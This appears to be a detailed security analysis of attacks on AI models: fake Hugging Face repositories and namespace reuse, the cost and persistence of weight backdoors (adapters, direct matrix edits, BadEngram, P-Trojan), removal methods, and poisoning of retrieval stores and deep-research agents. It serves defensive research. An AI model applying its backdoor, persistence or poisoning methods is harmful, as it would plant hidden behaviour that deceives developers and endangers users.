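An attacker can reach more people by posing as a known developer. In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text. Soon after, somebody published a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter with a nearly identical description. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that a security company identified it as malicious on 7 May. Users who followed the page's instructions ran a loading script, which fetched a program that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers.

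The fake had reached first place on the site's list of trending models. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, and mentions six more repositories with a similar script. The number of victims is unknown. HiddenLayer judged the figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. If so, the attacker faked the popularity that many downloaders take as a sign of safety. Anyone who compared the account name with OpenAI's would have seen that they differed.

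That comparison fails if the attacker holds the genuine name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed how this could happen. Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by author name and model name. When an author deleted an account, the site let someone else register the same author name, and any program that still requested the old model would then receive the new owner's file.

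The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for such abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They found several in each, registered one name from each catalogue and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers. When they deployed these models through the two platforms, they gained access to the machines running them. The attack was a demonstration, and they report removing the code from the Vertex AI model afterwards. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. Google has scanned its catalogue daily for orphaned models since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025.

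Users may get no warning when an attacker takes over the name of a deleted account. If the author deleted the account without transferring the model, programs that request it fail, which prompts somebody to investigate. If the author first transferred the model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and programs receive the attacker's file instead. A company that pins an exact version of the file or keeps its own copy avoids the substitution.

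### The attacker's risk of exposure

Cheng, Ding and colleagues call tampering with an LLM inherently risky for the attacker because of security review. Copies of a published checkpoint can remain on other people's computers after the uploader deletes the original, and investigators can still examine them with scanners invented years later. The risk to the attacker depends on who holds this evidence and whether it leads to a person.

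| Route | Evidence that remains | Who can examine it | What may identify the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in public data | Web archives and the training corpus | Anyone if the corpus is public, otherwise the developer | A website's owner or a commenter's account |
| Developer's staff or pipeline | Internal logs and the released weights | The developer, plus outsiders if the weights are open | A staff account |
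| Derivative or adapter | The uploaded file and its copies | Anyone with a copy | The uploader's account |
| Trusted name | The repository and its copies | The hosting site and downloaders | The account that registered the name |

People do look for malicious code, and they sometimes find it quickly. HiddenLayer caught the fake Privacy Filter while it was still trending, and one researcher scanned more than three million repositories. But Semgrep argues that reliable tools for detecting backdoors in model weights do not exist yet. All the malicious repositories described above were found through their code or templates, which may reflect what scanners search for as much as what attackers do.

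The threat of later discovery is also weaker when an attack works quickly. A program that steals passwords finishes within minutes, so a scan two years later takes nothing from the attacker. A backdoor in the weights that waits for a rare trigger is more exposed, because it has to stay undiscovered until somebody triggers it. Similarly, Anthropic points out that an attacker who poisons data must commit to the samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model.

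The chance that an attacker suffers personally is the product of three probabilities,

$$P(\text{penalty}) = P(\text{someone looks}) \times P(\text{the check succeeds}) \times P(\text{identification}),$$

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that somebody examines one tampered model in ten and that the examination succeeds half the time. If investigators can identify one anonymous uploader in a hundred, the uploader faces a penalty in one case out of 2,000. An employee whom the logs identify four times out of five faces one in 25 cases. These figures are invented, but they show why the same quality of review can deter an insider and leave an anonymous uploader almost untouched.

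Some attackers carry on even when they expect to be discovered. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog traced 3,501 Hugging Face pages from a November 2026 campaign to 175 accounts, most of them registered the year before. The pages advertised cheats for a computer game and led visitors to malware. They were not tampered models, but anyone can publish a model through the same kind of account. Hugging Face disabled them after JFrog's report. JFrog's researchers believe the attackers expected each wave of pages to last no more than a couple of days and prepared the next one in advance.

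## What does it cost to change a model's weights, and does the change last?

Attackers who expect to lose a published file within days need a cheap replacement. The cost of tampering with weights depends mainly on how many parameters the attacker trains. Retraining every parameter of a very large model requires expensive hardware, but researchers have installed backdoors by training a small fraction of the parameters or by editing a few matrices directly.

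### Memory for full training, adapters and edits

Training takes much more memory than running a model. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps a record of past updates for every parameter. In mixed precision, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, the computer typically holds five numbers per parameter. Two of them take 2 bytes each: a working copy of the weight and its gradient, which gives the direction of change that reduces the error. The other three take 4 bytes each: a precise copy of the weight and two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. For $N$ parameters, the memory is

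$$M_{\text{full}} = (2+2+4+4+4)\,N = 16N \text{ bytes}.$$

A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB, and one with 671 billion, the size of DeepSeek-V3, needs about 10.7 TB. Holding that much data takes two 80 GB accelerators for the smaller model and 135 for the larger. Training also stores activations, which take more memory as the texts get longer. Moving some of this data to main memory reduces the number of accelerators needed but slows training.

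An adapter avoids most of this because the base weights stay frozen. The computer still needs them to calculate the model's output, but it keeps no gradients or running averages for them. If each frozen weight takes $b$ bytes and the adapter has $n$ parameters, the memory before activations is

$$M_{\text{adapter}} \approx bN + 16n.$$

An adapter with 40 million parameters adds 0.64 GB. The frozen weights take up nearly all the rest, and storing each one in 4 bits reduces the total further.

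| Parameters | Full training | Frozen weights, 16-bit | Frozen weights, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 112 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 176 billion | 2.8 TB | 352 GB | 88 GB |
| 671 billion | 10.7 TB | 1.34 TB | 336 GB |

A good gaming graphics card has enough memory to train an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model. A 671-billion-parameter model needs several data-centre accelerators even for an adapter, but training the adapter takes only somewhat more memory than running the model.

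Direct editing can skip long training altogether. Part of a language model consists of matrices that turn an input vector $k$ into an output $Wk$. Suppose an editor wants one particular input $k^*$ to produce a new output $v^*$. The simplest edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^*}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives $v^*$, and any input perpendicular to $k^*$ gives the same output as before. For example, let $W$ be the two-by-two identity matrix, $k^* = (1,0)$ and $v^* = (1,3)$. The edited matrix leaves the input $(0,1)$ unchanged but turns $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0.6, 2.6)$. Edits can have side effects because they also change the outputs for inputs that partly resemble $k^*$.

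Researchers developed this kind of editing to correct facts in a model. BadEdit, the 2024 method that needed only 15 samples, adapted it to insert backdoors by making low-rank changes to a few layers.

### What researchers have paid

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. According to Digital Trends, which drew on a report in The Register, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably produce code with a serious security hole that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost under \$100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

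Digital Trends doesn't name the model or a trigger, and gives no false trigger rate. The model may therefore have written insecure code with or without a trigger, which an ordinary test would catch more easily than a backdoor. Ten examples is also far fewer than in *SilentCall*, where training on fewer than 750 never produced a backdoor. But the experiments taught different behaviours, and a hidden tool call that depends on a trigger may be harder to learn than a bad coding habit.

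ProjectDiscovery's credential-leaking backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, described earlier, used a trigger. A single rented graphics processor could plausibly train an adapter for a model of this size, but Help Net Security gives no price, training time or success rate.

Two other demonstrations needed similarly few resources. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes training a backdoor with fewer than 100 examples in 30 minutes on an A6000, a workstation graphics card. The backdoored model needed no separate adapter and ran with the same code as the original. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, reports training one LoRA adapter for each of five open-weight models with different architectures. The models behaved normally on the other tasks in the test, but every change they proposed to the Linux kernel contained the planted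 code. The result evidently did not depend on a peculiarity of one model, though so far the evidence comes from the company's own testing.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports the smallest change in this group. Tanveer altered about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters in Microsoft's Phi-2, or roughly 0.0002 per cent. After 300 training steps, which took 332 seconds, the model responded to the trigger with the marker "PWNED". On eight reference prompts without the trigger, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

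A five-letter marker is much easier to install than a useful attack. Tanveer also tried to make Phi-2 produce a formatted request to use a tool, but did not get the complete text after 10,000 steps and more than an hour. Mistral-7B learned to produce such requests in 2.2 hours, and Qwen3-8B in 2.9 hours. These runs did not test whether a program would have carried out the requests.

Results for the marker also varied widely. Eight of 18 models produced it in the main set of runs, some of which were incomplete. Two more produced it after larger changes to the weights, but a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters still had not after three hours. A model counted as a success if the marker appeared anywhere in one generated text, so these counts are not attack success rates. Side effects ranged from almost none in Phi-2 to severe in Phi-4-mini, where an edited copy produced the marker but its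 perplexity on the reference prompts rose from 33 to about 10,900.

The most detailed measurements for a large model come from Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*. This is the attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe on the built-in memory of newer models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, contains a large table of learned vectors and looks up entries according to the last few tokens of the text. A gate then determines how strongly each entry affects the model's calculation. In simplified form, the contribution is

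$$\Delta h = \alpha\, W_o\, e,$$

where $e$ is the retrieved entry, $W_o$ is a learned matrix and $\alpha$ is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on both the entry and the context. A trigger that opens the gate can thus have a large effect, while other text leaves the backdoor inactive.

Fogel and colleagues froze the table and the rest of the model and trained only the 32.8 million parameters (0.019 per cent of the total) that process the entries and control the gates. At 16 bytes each, these parameters need about 0.5 GB of training memory, although the attacker must still be able to run the whole model. Training took 750 steps with one example per step.

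The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, it succeeded on 47.8 per cent of 115 test items with the trigger and 0.9 per cent without it. On 50 items from another set, AdvBench, the rates were 64.0 per cent and zero. The team trained a separate version of the model for each set, but the AdvBench version also reached 45.0 per cent on HarmBench without further training. The team wrapped every request in the same jailbreak text (a passage meant to get a model to ignore its rules), so the rates do not apply to plain requests. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the tampered model scored 84 per cent and the original 87 per cent, a gap that could be chance.

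Fogel and colleagues call the backdoor persistent because, in their checks, it remained after the model was saved and reloaded. An attacker needs this to distribute a tampered file, but it does not establish that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning by a customer.

These figures usually cover only the final, successful run, not the researchers' time or failed attempts. Fogel and colleagues, for example, adjusted a penalty in their training formula by trial and error after an earlier version opened the gate too widely. Later attackers can avoid part of that work by repeating a published method, so they may pay less than the first demonstration cost.

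### Getting the changed model adopted

An attacker also needs people to run the model, and these prices don't include the cost of finding them. The five malicious repositories that Düzgün found on Hugging Face drew few downloads. An attacker who spends \$100 on training may have to spend far more on an attractive description, a plausible account history or access to somebody else's account.

*BadEngram* claims that its attack needs less access than earlier ones because it leaves the main network untouched. That could be true if the memory table were stored in a separate file with weaker protection, but in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next the memory parameters are in the same set of files as the rest of the weights. An attacker who can replace those files can change any parameter, so changing only the memory saves computation but doesn't reduce the access needed. Fogel and colleagues propose delivering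 the altered file through a compromised model registry, a malicious mirror or a compromised process for republishing converted files, and they assume that the victim accepts it.

How hard it is to get people to adopt a tampered model also depends on how well it performs. Few people who tried the edited Phi-4-mini would download it, but a derivative that performs well can spread on its merits. A tampered model therefore has to both carry the attacker's change and perform well, and some of the cheapest edits above achieve only the first.

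### When a backdoor survives fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune the models they download, usually to adapt them to a task and without suspecting a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning data rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does not directly teach the model to ignore the trigger. Fine-tuning can still change the weights the backdoor depends on.

A simple approximation shows when that happens. Let $L_b$ measure how far the model's answers to triggered inputs are from the attacker's target, and let $g_b$ be the gradient of $L_b$. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the error on the company's clean data. A small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the backdoor's error to

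$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b^{\top} g_c.$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the step weakens the backdoor. If they are perpendicular, the step leaves the backdoor roughly unchanged. If they point in similar directions, training on clean data strengthens it.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the source of the "Current year: 2024" backdoor described earlier, made the persistence of backdoors a prominent concern. According to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. This training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely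 while keeping the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors themselves, so their work showed that such persistence is possible but did not estimate how common it would be.

Later results depend heavily on how the attacker made the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoors targeted the task of labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative. After installing each backdoor, the team fine-tuned the model on clean examples of the same task and then on programming and mathematics. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent after each of these three stages.

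| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet (fixed trigger of rare words) | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| BadNet-CE (trigger optimised for success) | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| BadEdit (direct edit) | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| P-Trojan (trigger optimised to last) | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

The two BadNet methods lost most of their effect, but P-Trojan, which selects its trigger so that clean training reinforces the backdoor, lost none. In the programming and mathematics stage, however, the team mixed clean film-review examples into the training so that the model would not forget the original task, as a company might also do. These examples helped preserve the backdoor too. Without them, P-Trojan's success rate on the Qwen model fell to 67 per cent, and accuracy on the film reviews fell to 81 per cent.

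Cui and colleagues explain the difference by the angle between the two gradients. On the film-review task, the cosine of that angle was 0.20 for a plain trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan. The plain trigger's success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent, which the one-step approximation above would not predict for a positive cosine. The approximation holds for small steps, whereas fine-tuning takes many steps, and the researchers measured the gradients only at the model's last layer. The angle may therefore help to rank triggers by how long they last, but not to predict how long any particular one will last.

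BadEdit may also be less durable than it appears. Its success rate hardly changed in the two models in the table, but it was only about 50 per cent to begin with. The task has two possible labels, and if the attacker's target was one of them, a clean model might give it about half the time. A stable rate of 50 per cent would then be weak evidence of a lasting backdoor. In the smallest model, BadEdit's rate fell from 69 to 48 per cent after clean training.

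In the same comparison, the smallest model labelled 70 per cent of ordinary sentences correctly immediately after BadEdit installed the backdoor, against about 90 per cent with the other methods. Unlike BadEdit, the other methods trained the model on this task while installing the backdoor. After clean training, the edited model also reached 90 per cent, so its low initial accuracy may reflect a lack of training on the task as much as damage from the edit.

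In experiments, other kinds of backdoor have partly survived further training. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggers the tampered model to reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that had never contained a backdoor, so a company checking only that score would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

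### Backdoors that appear after customisation

BadBone, a 2026 attack on image models, stays inactive until the victim customises the model by prompt learning, a lightweight form of adaptation, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. After that, an image containing the attacker's trigger activates it. In one test before customisation, images with the trigger produced the attacker's answer 0.10 per cent of the time, the same rate as for a clean model. After customisation, the attack worked close to 99 per cent of the time on standard image tests.

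The attacker doesn't need the victim's data and can prepare the backdoor with similar images. In one test, when the substitute images differed too much from the victim's, the customised model became almost useless for its task, which would alert the victim. The attack also assumes the victim follows the attacker's advice on matching the model's old labels to the new ones. Security researchers have not found BadBone in any deployed system.

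The study weakens the assumption that customisation can only make a backdoor fade. Tests that a company runs on the downloaded model may not cover the version it later deploys. The study does not show that the same method works on language models, which people more often customise with adapters or full fine-tuning.

### When compression removes the change

Quantization can erase small edits by accident because it rounds nearby values to the same number. In a simple scheme with $q$ bits, each weight becomes

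$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{q-1}-1}.$$

Suppose the largest weight in a matrix is 0.7. With 4 bits, the spacing $s$ is 0.1, so a weight of 0.02 and an edited weight of 0.04 both round to zero. With 8 bits, the spacing is about 0.0055 and the two weights remain distinct.

Tanveer applied this kind of rounding to edited copies of Phi-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, all of which had produced the marker beforehand. None produced the complete marker after rounding to either 4 or 8 bits, which suggests that very sparse edits can be fragile. The test used a simplified form of rounding instead of the file formats that people run. It did not measure whether the rounded models were still useful, and it did not cover an attacker who designs the change to survive rounding.

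*BadEngram* offers some contrary evidence. Fogel and colleagues found that their backdoor worked in a GGUF file, the format that many people use for quantized models. However, they wrote the changed parameters into an existing GGUF file rather than compressing a tampered full-precision model. An attacker who publishes the compressed version can do the same and check the result before release, so compression is a more reliable obstacle when the victim carries it out.

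### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A defender who knew a backdoor's trigger could train the model to respond to it normally. Huang and colleagues tested a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also disrupts the unknown backdoor. They tried it on Qwen3-8B, used as an agent that works with files, calendars and bank accounts. The original backdoors made the model delete files, send data to an outsider or transfer money, among other things.

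Installing a second backdoor as a defence erased the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In the others, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to activate the defender's new behaviour. The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. A defender who knows nothing about the original can match its type only by luck.

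The unlearning step removed most of the remaining backdoors. Huang and colleagues used two versions. The first trained the model to continue the user's task when the known trigger appeared, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. The second trained the model to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the rate fell below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. The first version also reduced the model's success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points, a noticeable loss for a model that completed only 50 to 69 per cent of those tasks before any tampering.

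An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. When the team put two to four into the same model, adding the defender's backdoor erased each one only about 36 per cent of the time. Unlearning then removed 19 of 21 backdoors. If unlearning removed each backdoor independently at that rate, about two in three models with four backdoors would lose them all. But the removals may not be independent, because the team's results suggest that backdoors installed together reinforce one another.

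These success rates are high for a method that does not need the trigger, but the tests used only one model and backdoors installed by ordinary fine-tuning. The method might do worse against P-Trojan, which was designed to withstand further training. In one case the researchers examined, the model's internal activations still contained traces of the original trigger after the harmful behaviour had stopped.

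Pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, gave inconsistent results. When Tanveer pruned the least active 1 per cent of rows in selected matrices, Phi-2 still produced the full marker, but Llama-3.2-3B did not. In the BadBone tests, a defence called CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the model too degraded to rely on, and another called D-BR left the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning as a precaution is also risky, because fine-tuning or compression can weaken a model's safeguards while leaving its task performance intact, according to Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance that Help Net Security describes.

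Researchers can confirm that a backdoor is gone only because they know its trigger. Huang and colleagues could run the original trigger again and count harmful actions. A company with a suspect model doesn't know the trigger, so it cannot tell whether removal worked, as it did in 35 of 40 cases, or failed, as it did in the other five. The company also has to accept the loss in ability even if the model never contained a backdoor.

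### Replacing the whole model

Replacing a model's weights with those of an unrelated model removes a backdoor in the old ones, even if nobody knew about it and however well it resisted fine-tuning. New releases make this routine, as companies move from their old derivatives to newer official models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for instance, appeared on 26 August 2026 as a preview of the architecture planned for the next generation, Qwen4.

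The attacker can respond by tampering with the new release. In the earlier formula for the cost per working version, a backdoor that never survives an update has $s = 0$, so the attacker pays the full cost each time:

$$C_{\text{version}} = C_{\text{change}} + C_{\text{adoption}}.$$

Changing a model of moderate size costs around \$100, so the second term is likely to dominate. An uploader with an established following can publish a tampered copy of every new model at little extra cost.

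Replacing a model is also less effective when the new one shares a source with the old one. Poisoned web pages can remain in the archives that a developer uses for its next training run. A backdoor may also pass from one model to another through training data, since many developers train a smaller "student" model on examples produced by a larger "teacher". Huang and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues (2026) in which an attacker poisoned material that the teacher encountered, and the student learned to leak data. Semgrep also raises the problem of inherited behaviour and doubts that users would recognise it.

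Some companies replace their models slowly. A company that has pinned a version with a backdoor keeps the backdoor until its next upgrade.

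## What does it cost to change an external data store instead?

If a company replaces its model but keeps its documents, text planted in the data store may still work with the new model. Planting text also takes very little computing power. In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues needed one to three GPT-4 queries for each planted text of about 30 words, and they trained nothing. How hard the attack is therefore depends mostly on who can write to the store. Anyone can post on a public forum, but only a few engineers may be able to change a collection of approved manuals.

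### The two conditions for a planted document

A planted document changes an answer only if the retriever selects it for the attacker's chosen question and the model then gives the attacker's answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $R$ the false answer, $D$ the store, $\Gamma$ the set of planted texts and $E_k$ the $k$ texts that the retriever ranks highest. A planted text $P$ should then satisfy

$$P \in E_k(Q;\, D\cup\Gamma) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{LLM}(Q,\{P\}) = R.$$

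The second condition involves only the planted text $P$, because a model that gives the false answer after reading $P$ alone is more likely to give it when $P$ appears among genuine passages.

Zou and colleagues tested texts designed to meet only one of the two conditions. On Natural Questions, texts that repeated the question were always retrieved but produced the attacker's answer only 3 per cent of the time. False accounts that were not tailored to the retriever made up about half of the retrieved texts and succeeded for 69 per cent of questions. Texts designed to meet both conditions succeeded for 97 per cent. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several articles, the untailored false accounts succeeded every time. A plausible false article may therefore need no technical preparation if it covers the same names and events as the question.

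In the main experiments, the attacker planted five texts for each target question without being able to read the store or query the retriever or the LLM. With Google's PaLM 2 as the LLM, the attack succeeded for 97 per cent of questions on a store of 2.7 million texts, 99 per cent on one of 5.2 million and 91 per cent on one of 8.8 million. On a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages, the rates were 94 to 100 per cent. The size of the store mattered little because the model received only the five highest-ranked texts. In the smallest store, the five planted texts were about 0.0002 per cent of the collection but made up 96 per cent of the texts the model received.

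Ordinary testing would probably miss such an attack. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3 per cent of them, and no answer changed.

They also tried four simple defences. Rewording each question before retrieval lowered the attack's success rates from 97, 99 and 91 per cent to 87, 93 and 79. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing because the planted texts all differed. A perplexity filter could catch most planted texts only by rejecting many genuine ones. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five reduced planted texts to about a tenth of those given to the model, but the attack still succeeded for 41 per cent of HotpotQA questions, and longer inputs take more computation.

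### One document and newer models

Some attackers cannot place five coordinated texts per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five attacks of this kind on eight models. Its own attack planted a document of at most 100 words, and the study used only questions that the system had answered correctly from the clean store.

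PoisonedRAG succeeded for 25 to 73 per cent of questions with a single text, depending on the model and dataset. Other attacks often did better, but none was the most successful on every model. Newer models were not consistently safer. One attack succeeded for 91 to 99 per cent of questions on GPT-5.2, compared with 36 to 59 per cent on the older GPT-4o. A document that presented the false answer as a recent update succeeded for 69 to 91 per cent of questions on GPT-5.5.

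These rates probably overstate the harm, because they count every answer that contains the attacker's text, even one that mentions the false claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the difference on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one planted passage. Of 100 answers to HotpotQA questions, 60 contained the false answer, but a second model classified only 35 as endorsing it and another nine as unclear. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, human checks changed the rates by at most eight percentage points. The planted texts in those experiments usually filled the model's input, leaving little genuine text to contradict them.

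Many experiments also used simpler stores than companies have. *Confundo* (2026) notes that tests often use documents so short that the system never has to cut them into passages. Cutting a longer document can separate the false claim from the words that make the retriever select it. *Confundo* found that earlier attacks weakened under realistic document processing, while its own remained effective. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which also plants one document per question, acknowledges testing only four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with a simple question-answering prompt. These experiments show that a single document can change an answer, but not how often that would happen in a working company system.

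### What write access costs

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) places a trust boundary where documents enter the system, because outsiders may control the text and the store keeps it. It assesses the risk separately for each deployment, based on properties such as network exposure and the type of data source.

An attacker needs only an account and a few minutes to add text to a public wiki or forum, though moderators may remove it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia documents. Even if a company doesn't let outsiders edit its own store, it can still take in their text by copying such pages.

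Hundreds of employees and contractors may have access to a shared company drive. Any of them could add a false paragraph for almost no money, though the edit may leave a record under their account. An outsider would need a stolen password or an employee to save their document to the drive.

In a curated store, someone who knows the subject approves every change, so an attacker has to deceive or recruit that person, or gain an administrator's rights. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) calls the usual assumption that attackers have write access "often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores" and studies public pages instead.

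### Deep-research agents and public forums

A deep-research agent uses the web, in effect, as its data store, breaking a question into many searches and writing a report with sources. Zhang and colleagues tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The systems often retrieved the same pages for different questions on a topic. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube page for 11 questions about comparing products. An attacker can therefore choose a page to target without knowing how anyone will word a question.

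The researchers simulated the attack without posting anything. Their software added text to a page after the search engine had returned it and before the agent read it. The text promoted something fictional, such as a restaurant that does not exist. Success required the search to return the page, an event $E$, and the report to mention the fictional item, an event $M$:

$$P(M) = P(E)\,P(M \mid E).$$

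The table gives the results in per cent when the researchers added about 13 words to the search extract of one page per topic.

| System | Search returned the page | Report mentioned the item, if returned | Report mentioned the item, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |

In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads. The added text came at the end and made up at most 4 per cent of what the agents retrieved, but 18 to 31 per cent of the reports mentioned the fictional item.

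Success depended heavily on the topic. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the searches never returned the target page, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominated the results. A mention is also a weaker outcome than a wrong answer to a factual question, since the fictional restaurant might appear in a list beside real ones. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, to write their reports. The researchers could not test commercial products without altering the live web, so they counted the products' citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI Deep Research, so dependence on such pages is partly a design choice.

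### Documented cases outside experiments

After a draft of the study became public, several online communities, including Reddit communities about medical supplements, reported being targeted by posts intended to manipulate LLM answers, and they changed their moderation. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of the resulting reports recommended a compound that does not exist. The moderators' accounts are evidence of real attempts, but they do not establish that a real user received a false answer as a result.

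Two other incidents show that false public text can stay online for years. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after retrieving an 11-year-old Reddit joke. One editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, and they went unnoticed for more than a decade. Neither author was trying to mislead an AI system. There appears to be no well-documented case of an attacker poisoning a company's private store to mislead its assistant, although a company that discovered one would have little reason to publish it.

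### Is a store easier to review than weights?

A reviewer can read a suspicious passage, compare it with an earlier version and delete it. But nobody can read millions of passages, and random sampling works badly against small attacks. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of $m$ planted texts, an auditor must sample a fraction of the store equal to

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of five planted texts, a reviewer would have to check a random 45 per cent of the Natural Questions store, or 1.2 million of its 2.7 million texts. With a single planted text, the reviewer would have to check 95 per cent. Random sampling would detect TrojanRAG's attack far more easily because it planted about 6,000 passages.

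Because a planted document has to rank highly for the attacker's question, the auditor has a better method, which is to put the company's most important questions to the retriever and read the passages it returns. With 200 questions and five passages each, the auditor reads at most 1,000 passages, regardless of the size of the store. This method misses attacks on questions the auditor didn't think of and attacks that depend on a trigger in the question. An auditor checking a model's weights has no similar list of places to look.

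Version history also reduces the work, because a reviewer who trusts last month's store needs to read only what has changed since, though in a busy store that may still be hundreds of documents a day. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes well-disguised planted text as extremely hard to stop with filters that apply rules or look for unusual features, partly because LLMs struggle to tell false statements in their input from real knowledge.

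Zhang and colleagues tested three automatic filters, based on perplexity or similar measures, on 300 genuine extracts and 300 that contained planted text. They reported each filter's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the filter ranks a randomly chosen planted text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The three filters scored 0.675, 0.650 and 0.615.

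The planted text was also more fluent than the genuine text, so a conventional filter, which rejects text with high perplexity, would have removed the real comments first. Rejecting the most fluent text instead would hardly help. If scores on the best measure follow bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, a filter that rejects a tenth of the genuine extracts would catch only about a tenth of the planted ones.

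A language model could instead check each extract before the agent uses it. The researchers calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61 per cent, or by 7 to 11 per cent if only user-written pages were checked. They did not measure how many planted texts the check would catch.

### Restricting sources and recording changes

The simplest defence against text from strangers is to exclude it. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written sites in Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They still conclude that blocking harms the reports, arguing that the scale mostly reflects how well the model writes and can miss the loss of first-hand experience. That loss matters much more for restaurant advice than for a company whose own manuals answer its questions.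 A blocklist also doesn't protect against an insider or a hacked official site.

For internal stores, the equivalent is to limit who can write to them, require approval for important documents and record every change. Researchers have given these controls little attention. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 works and counted 42 attacks that plant content before retrieval, but only four defences that mainly protect the store's integrity or trace where its content came from. This is partly because permissions and change logs are seen as ordinary office technology rather than research topics. As a result, few studies have measured how well they work against planted text.

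A change log links each sentence to an account and a date, which deters insiders and speeds up repair, but it cannot show that a sentence is false. A separate log of the passages used to produce each answer lets the company find everyone who received the false information.

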